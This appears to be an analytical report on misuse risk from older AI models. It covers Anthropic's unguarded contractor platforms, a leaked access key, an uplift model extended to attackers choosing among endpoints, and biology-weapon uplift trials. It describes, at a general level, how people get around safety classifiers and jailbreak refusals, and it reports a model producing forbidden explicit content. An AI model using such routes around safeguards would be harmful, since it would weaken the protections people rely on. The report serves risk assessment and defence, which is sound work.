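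### Unguarded routes to strong models

However, the model that sets the level of risk may not be an old one. Attackers choose among endpoints, and a very capable model with a gap in its safeguards is more useful to them than a mediocre one with weak refusals.

Anthropic's contractor platforms were such an endpoint, because the classifiers that block biology content did not run on them for eleven months. The gap began when the company first released a model with those classifiers, so it affected the models that Anthropic considered capable enough to need them. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges during the gap, roughly 2,700 each, and the vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating prepared answers. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered these platforms a possible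 source of risk.

Most people could not use this route, because it required a job with one of Anthropic's vendors. But Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got one, for instance as a red teamer, because many vendors screened applicants poorly. Getting such a job takes longer than typing a known jailbreak into ChatGPT, but it requires no skill in evading classifiers, and it came with months of access to a stronger model.

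Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Its review of the records found no clearly concerning misuse, but this supports its view less firmly than it might seem to, because staff did not read every high-risk transcript. The Next Web reports that of the 1,197 transcripts Anthropic marked as high risk, 757 came from its own teams and about 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. If an attacker had taken a red-teaming job, their transcripts would most likely have been in the red-teaming group, so staff could have missed them.

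In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a separate incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included an even stronger model, Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, without the blocking biology classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. thezvi thought it unlikely that anyone had used this access for biological weapons, and worried most that someone had used it to copy the model's abilities. thezvi also concluded from the classifier gap that if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them rather than used a jailbreak.

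These cases are consistent with the menu argument, but they correct a common version of it, which assumes that the oldest model is always the least guarded. Withdrawing every legacy model would have made almost no difference to a contractor with unfiltered access to Anthropic's strongest models, though the older models were still an option for everyone without that access.

The same reasoning applies to models from other companies. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety measures, told NBC News that a model "just as powerful" but without guardrails would inevitably come along. In October 2025, an attacker who lost access to o4-mini could have downloaded gpt-oss-120b and used the same jailbreak, which was slightly more likely to work. OpenAI could therefore have reduced the risk by withdrawing o4-mini only to the extent that gpt-oss-120b would have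 helped the attacker less.

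## How capability, safeguards and alternatives combine into net risk

Arguments for light safeguards rely mostly on capability tests, while arguments about the least guarded model rely mostly on safeguard tests. The two sides therefore often cite figures with no common unit, such as a score on a virology test and a jailbreak success rate. Clymer and colleagues convert both kinds of result into the time a person needs to cause harm, and then convert that time into expected damage. Their calculation covers a single AI assistant, but it extends fairly easily to someone who can choose between an old model and a new one.

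### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation an *uplift model*. It covers novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, who work for more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. The longer they work, the more likely they are to succeed. A capable assistant raises their chance of success for the same amount of work, while safeguards use up part of their time.

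*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the research from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents the uplift model as the link between safeguard tests and decisions about releasing a model. Without such a link, a developer can measure how long its safeguards delay people but can't tell whether the delay is long enough.

The calculation needs seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Basis for the estimate |
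|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts (here, per year) | Judgment of threat experts |
| *D* | Expected damage from each success | Judgment of threat experts |
| *f*(*t*) | How common it is for a person to spend time *t* on an attempt | Judgment of threat experts |
| *pₙₒₙₑ*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no assistant | Judgment of threat experts |
| *pₚᵣₑ*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the assistant and no safeguards | Capability tests |
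| *Q* | Harmful requests a person makes per day to the unrestricted assistant | Capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Safeguard tests |

Equation 1 defines uplift as the risk with the safeguarded assistant available, minus the risk with no assistant:

*U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

Equation 2 gives the risk with no assistant:

*R*(none) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *pₙₒₙₑ*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

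The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. For each length of time, it multiplies the chance of success after that much work by the share of people who would work that long, then adds the results. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

One text version of the paper has *pₚᵣₑ*, the curve for the unrestricted assistant, in equation 2. This must be a slip, because Clymer and colleagues define *pₙₒₙₑ* for this case and no other equation uses it. Also, safeguards can only slow a person down, so subtracting the risk from the unrestricted assistant would give zero or negative uplift for every assistant, however dangerous.

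Equation 3 repeats the calculation for the safeguarded assistant:

*R*(post) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *pₚₒₛₜ*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Equation 4 shows how to get the new curve, *pₚₒₛₜ*, from the results of the safeguard tests:

*pₚₒₛₜ*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *pₚᵣₑ*(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose a person makes two useful requests a day, so 20 requests take 10 days with the unrestricted assistant. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 15 days, the person has the same chance of success on day 25 that they would otherwise have had on day 10. In this calculation, the safeguards only delay the person, so they prevent harm only when someone runs out of time or patience before day 25, such as a person who would give up after three weeks.

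The inability argument is that *pₚᵣₑ* is barely higher than *pₙₒₙₑ*. If the two curves are the same, the uplift can't be positive, whatever the value of *E*. If *pₚᵣₑ* is much higher, the developer has to show that *E* is large compared with the time people are willing to spend. AISI expects that a case built on safeguards will usually still include some claims about inability, for example that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

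Measures outside the AI company change other terms in the calculation. A better vaccine would lower *D*, and more secure infrastructure would make attempts less likely to succeed. Such measures reduce the risk from every model, old or new, unlike a classifier on one company's newest model.

### What the uplift model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and say that some are false, though they think a developer can choose each one so that the result overstates the risk. They also call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

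One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires, so the equations use the same *a* and *D* with and without it. But an assistant might also encourage people to try something they would have thought hopeless, or help them do more damage when they succeed. If an assistant raises the number of attempts by 30%, expected damage rises by 30% even if each person's chance of success stays the same.

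Another assumption is that people make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unrestricted assistant. That doesn't fit someone who is stuck on a single step, which is the case thezvi worries about. Evading the safeguards takes that person *E*(1), the time needed to get one answer, which may be far less than the time needed to get fifty. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. It is also hard to make when there are many ways to cause the harm, because the developer can't easily write a set of test requests that represents them all.

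The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year. But one well-publicized attack might inspire others, or many people might make attempts at once after a jailbreak spreads online.

The most important simplification for legacy models, which the list of six omits, is that the equations compare using one assistant with using none. In the equations, a person who finds the assistant's safeguards too difficult keeps working on them anyway, and can lose so much time that they end up less likely to succeed than someone who never used AI. A real person would probably give up on that assistant and try another.

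### Letting people choose

The extension below is not in the paper by Clymer and colleagues, and its numbers are invented. It keeps their inputs but gives each person a menu of endpoints. Let *pᵢ*(*t*) be the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt and uses endpoint *i*, after subtracting the time lost to its safeguards. Let *p₀*(*t*) be the chance without AI. If people choose whatever gives them the best chance, the total risk is:

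*R*(menu) = *a* × *D* × ∫ max(*p₀*(*t*), *p₁*(*t*), *p₂*(*t*), …) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The net misuse risk of an old model is *R* when the model is available minus *R* when it isn't. The old model adds risk only if it meets the *weakest-link condition*, which is that some people have a better chance of success with it than with any other option, including using no AI.

One AI model can count as several options for misuse, since its endpoints may have different safeguards. The contractor platforms that The Next Web reported on would be a separate option from the public API, with the same capability but safeguards that are much easier to evade.

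Suppose 100 people a year each spend 10 weeks on an attempt. Each week of useful work raises a person's chance of success by 0.10 percentage points without AI, 0.17 points with an old model and 0.25 points with a new one. Getting past the old model's safeguards takes no time. The ratios between these rates are close to those Anthropic measured for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in its planning trial, but that trial graded written plans, so it does not support the rates themselves.

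Without AI, the expected number of successes is 100 × 10 × 0.10%, or 1.0 a year. With the old model it is 1.7. With the new model, it depends on how many of the ten weeks people lose to evading the safeguards:

| Weeks to evade the new model | Successes if everyone uses the new model | Successes with both models available | Successes after the old model is retired | Saved by retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
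| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The break-even point is 3.2 weeks, because the remaining 6.8 weeks with the new model are worth as much as 10 weeks with the old one (6.8 × 0.25 = 10 × 0.17). People prefer the old model above that point, but below it they prefer the new one in spite of its safeguards, so retiring the old one changes nothing. At eight weeks, using the new model is worse than using no AI, so people work without AI once the old model is gone, and retiring it can't save more than 0.7.

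### Why better safeguards on the new model make the old one matter more

Suppose the developer improves the new model's safeguards so that evading them takes six weeks instead of one. Expected successes fall from 2.25 to 1.7 a year, so the public is safer. But the old model's net misuse risk rises from 0 to 0.7, even though that model hasn't changed, because people now have a reason to use it.

An old model's net misuse risk is lowest when the new model is badly guarded, so a developer can't tell from a figure of zero alone whether the old model is harmless or the new one is worse. In the example with one week of evasion, withdrawing only the old model prevents no successes and withdrawing only the new model prevents 0.55, but withdrawing both prevents 1.25. A company that assessed its models one at a time would therefore miss more than half of the risk it could remove.

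The developer could strengthen the old model's safeguards instead of retiring it. If the new model's safeguards take four weeks to evade, safeguards that take about 1.2 weeks to evade on the old model would bring it down to the same 1.5 successes. That would reduce risk as much as retirement without forcing ordinary customers to move. To make each model no better than working without AI, the developer would need safeguards that take six weeks to evade on the new model and about 4.1 weeks on the old one. The less capable model therefore needs weaker safeguards, as defenders of proportional safeguards argue, but it still needs substantial ones.

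An old model that gives no uplift adds no misuse risk, even without safeguards. If it gave only 0.10 points a week, nobody would gain by using it instead of working without AI. A model with slight uplift adds very little risk. At 0.11 points a week, it would become the weakest link only if evading the new model's safeguards took more than 5.6 weeks, and retiring it could never prevent more than 0.1 successes a year.

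If the two models are equally useful for a harm, people will choose the less guarded one. Suppose both give 0.25 points a week, and evading the new model's safeguards takes one week. Everyone then uses the old model, and retiring it prevents 0.25 successes a year. The difference in safeguards now determines the choice, though it was irrelevant when the new model was more capable. For harms that take little skill, an old model may well be as useful as its successor, even if it is far behind in virology.

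These results assume that people choose the option most likely to succeed. Suppose instead that everyone uses the old model out of habit, and that the new model's safeguards take only a week to evade. Retiring the old model would move everyone to its more capable successor, and expected successes would rise from 1.7 to 2.25. Retirement can never increase harm if everyone chooses perfectly, but with real people it might if the successor's safeguards are poor.

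The choice between retiring an old model and strengthening its safeguards can also depend on how long each would take. Clymer and colleagues used their uplift model to simulate what happens when someone releases a universal jailbreak for a safeguarded assistant. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because people needed time to finish their attempts. Their hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month. Retiring a model with Anthropic's minimum 60 days' notice would take longer than that, but less than three months. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice, so it would have to use its safety exception or add safeguards in the meantime.

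### People who give up early and people who do not

Everyone in the example works for ten weeks, but the uplift model allows patience to vary from person to person, which strongly affects the choice between AI models.

If evading the new model's safeguards still takes four weeks, once, at the start, someone who spends 10 weeks on an attempt has a 1.7% chance of success with the old model and a 1.5% chance with the new one. Someone who spends 20 weeks has a 3.4% chance with the old model but a 4.0% chance with the new one, because 16 useful weeks remain after the evasion. The chances are equal at 12.5 weeks. Retiring the old model would therefore hinder people who would spend less time than that, but would not affect those who would spend more, who are also the most likely to succeed.

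Someone who can find a universal jailbreak and keep using it faces roughly this kind of one-off delay. Bans and frequent repairs instead force people to keep finding new ways past the safeguards. Suppose every week of useful work with the new model requires another half week of evasion. Two-thirds of a person's time is then useful, which gives about 0.167 points per week. The old model gives 0.17, so it is slightly better no matter how long someone works. For patient attackers, the time it takes to find a first jailbreak may matter less than how long that jailbreak keeps working.

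Net risk also depends on how the chance of success grows with time worked. The example counts every useful week equally, but in a long project the last few weeks may matter most, because a half-finished weapon does no harm. Suppose the chance of success grows with the square of the time worked, and each option gives the same result as before after ten full weeks. Losing four weeks then leaves a person with 36% of their original chance instead of 60%. That loss cuts expected successes with the new model from 2.5 to 0.9, which is fewer than without AI, and retiring the old model prevents 0.7 expected successes instead of 0.2. The same test result, that the new model's safeguards take four weeks to evade, can therefore support quite different decisions about the old model.

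### Marginal and absolute risk

So far we have assumed that attackers can choose only between one company's two models and no AI. Real attackers can also use other companies' models, including ones they can download for free. Suppose one of these free models has no safeguards and adds 0.15 points a week. Attackers could then expect at least 1.5 successes a year by using it. Even if the new model's safeguards take six weeks to evade, retiring the old model would prevent only 0.2 expected successes a year, compared with 0.7 if the free model didn't exist. If the free model were as useful to attackers as the old one, retiring the old one would prevent none.

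A developer that cites this to claim its old model adds no risk would be confusing two kinds of risk that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report separates. *Marginal* risk is what a company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. *Absolute* risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like that company's. According to thezvi, who likes the practice, Anthropic assessed both again in the August edition.

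Marginal and absolute risk can differ sharply. Suppose two companies each offer an old model like the one in the example, and the safeguards on their new models take six weeks to evade. Either company can correctly calculate that retiring only its own old model would prevent no successes, because people would use the other company's. Retiring both would prevent 0.7 successes a year. Each old model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, even though the absolute risk from offering such models is 0.7 successes a year.

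Anthropic cites a version of this problem as its reason for the distinction. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one company paused to add protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. This is the weakest-link argument applied to companies instead of endpoints, but Anthropic draws a different conclusion from it, that one company can't secure the industry alone. A company that keeps a poorly guarded old model available could use the same reasoning to excuse doing so.

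The policy makes that excuse harder to use. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain the benefits of keeping its existing models or building stronger ones. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These reports cover every publicly available model, including old ones. GovAI points out that assessing both kinds of risk also lets the company signal that it considers the industry's overall risk too high.

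For legacy models, net misuse risk is defined as the marginal risk from one model rather than from a whole company. The alternatives it is measured against include the developer's own newer model, whereas Anthropic's marginal measure includes only other developers' systems. An old model can therefore have a net misuse risk of zero even when the company as a whole adds a great deal of risk.

The choice of baseline also affects how risk appears to change over time. If a developer compares each new model with whatever is already available, the baseline includes every older model. In the example, a new model with no safeguards adds 1.5 successes compared with no AI, but only 0.8 compared with a world that already has the old model. Each release in a long series could therefore look acceptable even if together they increased risk a lot. A fixed baseline avoids this. For its threshold on novel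 weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a team that has the model with a team in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. By that standard, the help a 2025 model gives still counts in full, even after ten better models have come out.

Clymer and colleagues are slightly ambiguous about the baseline. Their equations define it as a world with no AI assistant, but their summary describes it as the existing level of risk if the developer did not release this particular assistant. In 2026 these two baselines are very different. The second, marginal baseline is right for a developer that wants to know what would happen if it withdrew one model next month. It would badly mislead a regulator deciding what every developer should do with old models, because the regulator's rule would also change the available alternatives.

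### Where the two views differ

People on both sides could accept all of these formulas and still disagree about a particular old model, because they would put different numbers into them. They differ most over inputs other than the number of attempts and the damage per success. In the extended formula, those two inputs multiply the result, so they affect whether the difference is worth acting on but not which endpoint is the weakest link. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If retiring a model cut the yearly chance of a disaster on that scale by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected benefit would be $16 billion a year. Estimates of such chances vary widely. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report puts the risk from novel weapons at up to about 1 in 50 per decade, and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

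The main disagreement is about how much the old model raises a person's chance of success at a specific harm. Those who would tolerate weak safeguards think the increase is close to zero for the worst harms, so the other inputs hardly matter. Their critics think it is often large enough to be useful, particularly to beginners, which makes the time needed to evade each model's safeguards important. The old model is more useful to an attacker than the new one only if the new model's safeguards take enough extra time to evade to offset its greater capability. The critics believe that recent safeguards have made this difference in evasion time large, while someone who expects new jailbreaks to appear quickly and keep working would estimate a much smaller difference.

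The two sides also disagree about what people would use instead if the old model disappeared, which tests can help answer. Another disagreement is whether a developer may cite other companies' poorly guarded models as evidence that its own adds little risk, which is partly a question of responsibility.

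## How much an older model can help with biological and chemical weapons

When developers claim that a model is too limited to be dangerous, they are most often talking about biological weapons. Researchers have tested that claim by asking people to write plans, answer difficult biology questions and work in a laboratory, some with AI and some without. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the results are direct evidence about what an old model can do.

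### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 lighter protections than Claude Opus 4 partly because of a trial in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but none of Anthropic's models, and the test group had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

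| | Score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |
| Anthropic's threshold | 70% (2.8 × 25%) | 2.8 times |

Sonnet 4 stays below the 70% threshold on any reasonable reading of these figures. Anthropic's report does not define the ±, but even if 11 points is one standard error, a 95% interval would reach only about 64%. Opus 4's range of 50% to 76% includes the threshold, so the trial could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it. The two models' ranges also overlap slightly, between 50% and 53%, so the trial is stronger evidence that Sonnet 4 is below the threshold than that it differs from Opus 4.

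The control group's score matters just as much, because every ratio depends on it. If that group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have exactly met the threshold. Sonnet 4 would have needed a control score of 15%. A shift of a few points is quite possible in a small trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier uplift studies for having very few participants, such as 8 to 10.

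The scores are hard to interpret because one serious mistake can make a plan useless, however many points the rest of it earns. A plan graded 42% isn't 1.7 times as likely to work as one graded 25%. Everyone who used Opus 4 had critical failures in their plan. That is reassuring about a plan written in two days, but less so about a project lasting months, because a person would have time to find some of the mistakes.

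### What the models know about virology

Tests without human participants are cheaper, and Anthropic has run them on more models. These were the highest scores for the models under each level of protection in February 2026:

| Test | Lighter protection | Heavier protection | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | Threshold 0.8 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | Threshold 0.8 |
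| Virology questions with images | 0.397 (Sonnet 3.7) | 0.483 (Opus 4.6) | Human experts 0.221 |

The long tasks require a model to work through a complete process by itself, and allow five attempts. The two groups fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but Haiku 4.5 is only 0.04 below it. Haiku 4.5 also beat Sonnet 4 on that task, although Anthropic describes Sonnet 4 as its most capable model under the lighter protections. Sonnet 4's result in the planning trial therefore may not apply to Haiku 4.5.

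On the virology questions, even the lightly protected models beat the experts, and the best of them scored nearly twice as high as the experts did. Anthropic reports these scores to track a trend and sets no threshold for them. If answering such questions were the main obstacle to making a weapon, all of these models would already be dangerous. The case for light protection therefore depends on the main obstacle being something else, such as planning a long project or doing the laboratory work.

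Studies of still older models mostly found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past trials, reports that Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts. The think tank RAND concluded from an exercise that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND and OpenAI might have overstated their results, because RAND had tested planning, OpenAI had tested finding information, and neither had tested making anything. Small studies can also miss real effects. Even so, the evidence for low uplift is stronger for Claude 3 than for any model near Opus 4, because Claude 3 did worse on the same general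 kind of test.

Much less evidence exists on chemical weapons. Every test in Anthropic's February summary of chemical and biological capabilities is about biology. The company prioritizes biology because it thinks chemical attackers would need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities more chances to catch them. That is a reason to expect less damage from a chemical attack, but it isn't evidence about how much an old model would help with one.

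### Beginners, experts and two thresholds

Anthropic's policy has one threshold for models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and another for models that can help skilled teams develop new ones. A model will probably reach the first threshold sooner, because people with basic training mainly need knowledge that experts already have.

Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had been "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer say this of its current models. The assessment of the two older models covers only skilled users. Both had the heavier protections, and in February Anthropic wrote that its models under those protections "potentially do meet" the threshold for beginners. A 2025 model can therefore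 be well below the threshold for skilled users and possibly above the one for beginners.

Skilled users seem to get limited help, and the evidence for this is fairly consistent. In a trial for the February report, scientists with PhD-level expertise wrote laboratory protocols that contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic considers an average of 1.8 or more enough to rule out the higher level of danger. Specialists who questioned Opus 4.6 for two days found that it sped up research, but that it had poor strategic judgment and did not consistently produce original ideas. Opus 4 is weaker, so it was probably even less useful.

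The September report also describes a skilled researcher, in a region where Anthropic does not offer its services, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on a dangerous form of bird flu. Anthropic does not assert that the researcher intended harm. Its classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, so all of the exchanges took place on older ones, first Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic deprecated it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and substantially less help than a stronger model would have given.

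This case supports both views of legacy models. The researcher ended up on the less guarded models, as the weakest-link argument predicts, and when Sonnet 4 was deprecated, only switched to another lightly protected one. But switching to weaker models also seems to have reduced the help the researcher could get. Anthropic made that estimate by examining the conversations, without a comparison group, and someone who sends thousands of messages presumably finds the answers useful for something.

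### From written answers to laboratory work

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no technical instruction. Three of the five tasks together modeled the core of a process for making a virus.

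One study compared 76 people who could use the internet with 77 who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3, with safety classifiers switched off. Only four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%).

This result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*,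 a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect.

A modest effect could still matter. If the chance of success in real attempts also rose by a factor of 1.4, which is far from certain, expected damage would be 40% higher under the uplift model. Anthropic writes that even a relatively modest increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority.

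The trial's records suggest why the models did not help more. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but they were about as likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed analysis. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check for this effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

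The same generation of models made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of that lead may come from the novices' extra time.

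In this study, the models also often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so a more practiced user might get more from the same model. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. At least for these tasks, getting around the refusals of mid-2025 models took little extra effort.

The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results from practical work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, and that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, the fivefold figure covers only writing protocols, and the laboratory result does not show how many novices would have succeeded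 without AI.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit, but nearly everyone in their trial was close to a beginner. An old model that gives a novice little help might therefore still help a biology graduate, who is closer to the person Anthropic's policy describes.

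### How much depends on hands-on skill?

The gap between work on a computer and work in a laboratory has revived an older argument about tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this argument. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise, and past efforts to describe the construction of pathogens in writing. From these cases they list what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can put these things into words.

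Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through producing live poliovirus. If they are right, models older than Sonnet 4 could already give dangerous help, and weak safeguards on them matter a great deal. They also object that existing benchmarks overlook how AI can help people who already have skills.

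Their evidence shows that the models could give accurate instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them or would do worse with the internet alone. The man in the Norwegian case succeeded years before these models existed, so his case suggests that the chance of success without AI is higher than many people assume, but it doesn't show that AI raises that chance.

Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that much of the relevant skill cannot be written down, because some of it is skill that people have without realizing it and some exists only in teams that have worked together. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a new site in Kazakhstan, the staff had detailed protocols and samples but still needed the original scientists'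 help on site, and it took five years to achieve production. She adds that a beginner cannot tell when a model's instructions are wrong, and that most assessments cover only the first stage of a long process.

Her historical cases come mainly from state programs, which tried to do more than a small group might attempt. They are still a good reason not to treat a high score on a written plan as a sign that its author could carry it out.

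The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected one task, growing cells, to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the AI group managed it. That fits Brent and McKelvey's claim that people can learn hands-on skills without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Ouagrham-Gormley would expect that result. If videos can teach much of the tacit knowledge, they also raise the chance of success without AI, so an old model may add little danger even where the overall danger is not small.

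### Evidence that would settle the question

To show that a particular old model is below the limit, a developer would first have to say whose abilities it is worried about and how much uplift is too much. It should then require the top of the estimated range, not just the central estimate, to fall below that limit. Sonnet 4 passes this test in the planning trial and Opus 4 fails it. Whether the mid-2025 models pass in the laboratory depends on the limit, since the pooled results are compatible with anything from slightly worse performance to a 2.6-fold improvement.

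A convincing laboratory trial would have to be large. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. They could use fewer people by measuring progress through intermediate steps, but would then have to show that such progress makes final success more likely. The participants should include people with some biology training and skilled AI users, since a trial of beginners alone could understate the risk. The tasks should be safe stand-ins that test the same skills.

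To estimate net misuse risk, the trial would also need a third group, with access to the other models an attacker could use if the old one disappeared. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison between models, which the AI developer Reflection made before releasing Beam. In a small trial, novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model that was already available. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. A comparison between two models cannot establish that by itself, because both could help novices more than the internet alone does.

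Developers cannot run a large trial for every old model, so they will have to infer some models' results from those of others. That is reasonable if the model without a trial scores lower on every relevant test than a model that has passed one. Haiku 4.5 does not meet this condition when compared with Sonnet 4. For a model that people can download, researchers would also have to test a version retrained to be as helpful as possible, since an attacker could make one.

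## Harms for which an older model is already capable enough

A model's limited ability is most reassuring for weapons, because someone who completes most of the steps still has no weapon. It is less reassuring for many other crimes, such as email scams. A scam email has to be fluent and plausible, and a model that already writes well gains little at that task by getting better at mathematics or virology. For such crimes, a legacy model may be nearly as useful as its more capable successor.

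### Threshold harms and saturating harms

A model gives very little help with a *threshold harm* until its ability passes a certain level, whereas its help with a *saturating harm* grows quickly with ability at first but soon levels off.

Suppose an old model has an ability of 40 and its successor has 80. If a threshold harm requires an ability of 60, only the successor can help with it, and it helps fully. Now suppose that help with a saturating harm follows the curve 1 − e^(−ability/10), where 1 is the most help any model could give. The old model gives 98% of that maximum and its successor gives 99.97%, so doubling the ability adds very little help.

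A case from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse resembles a threshold harm. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. A rocket that steers almost correctly still misses, but this case doesn't prove that a better model would have made the rocket work.

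For a saturating harm, where extra capability adds little once a model is good enough, an older model is about as useful as its successor, so weak refusals on it matter a great deal. But many other models, including free ones, are probably good enough too. The older model can therefore give a lot of uplift compared with no AI and still add almost no misuse risk beyond what those other models already pose.

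Only the quality of each piece of work levels off. A fraudster whose model writes well enough can still do ten times the damage by sending ten times as many messages. The number of messages depends on price, speed and how long the accounts stay open, and an older or smaller model may be just as good on all three.

### Explicit content from Opus 4.6

Much weaker models can write sexually explicit text, so an older model's limited ability barely reduces this harm. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that Claude Opus 4.6 produced explicit content in 10 out of 10 direct requests, without a jailbreak, although Anthropic's rules forbid it. By August 2026, Opus 4.6 was a legacy model, but it was still handling about 1.17 million API requests a day.

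Scott's article is a short, secondhand news brief, and ten requests is a small sample. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a model that complies only about 69% of the time. Even that rate would make little practical difference, since a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

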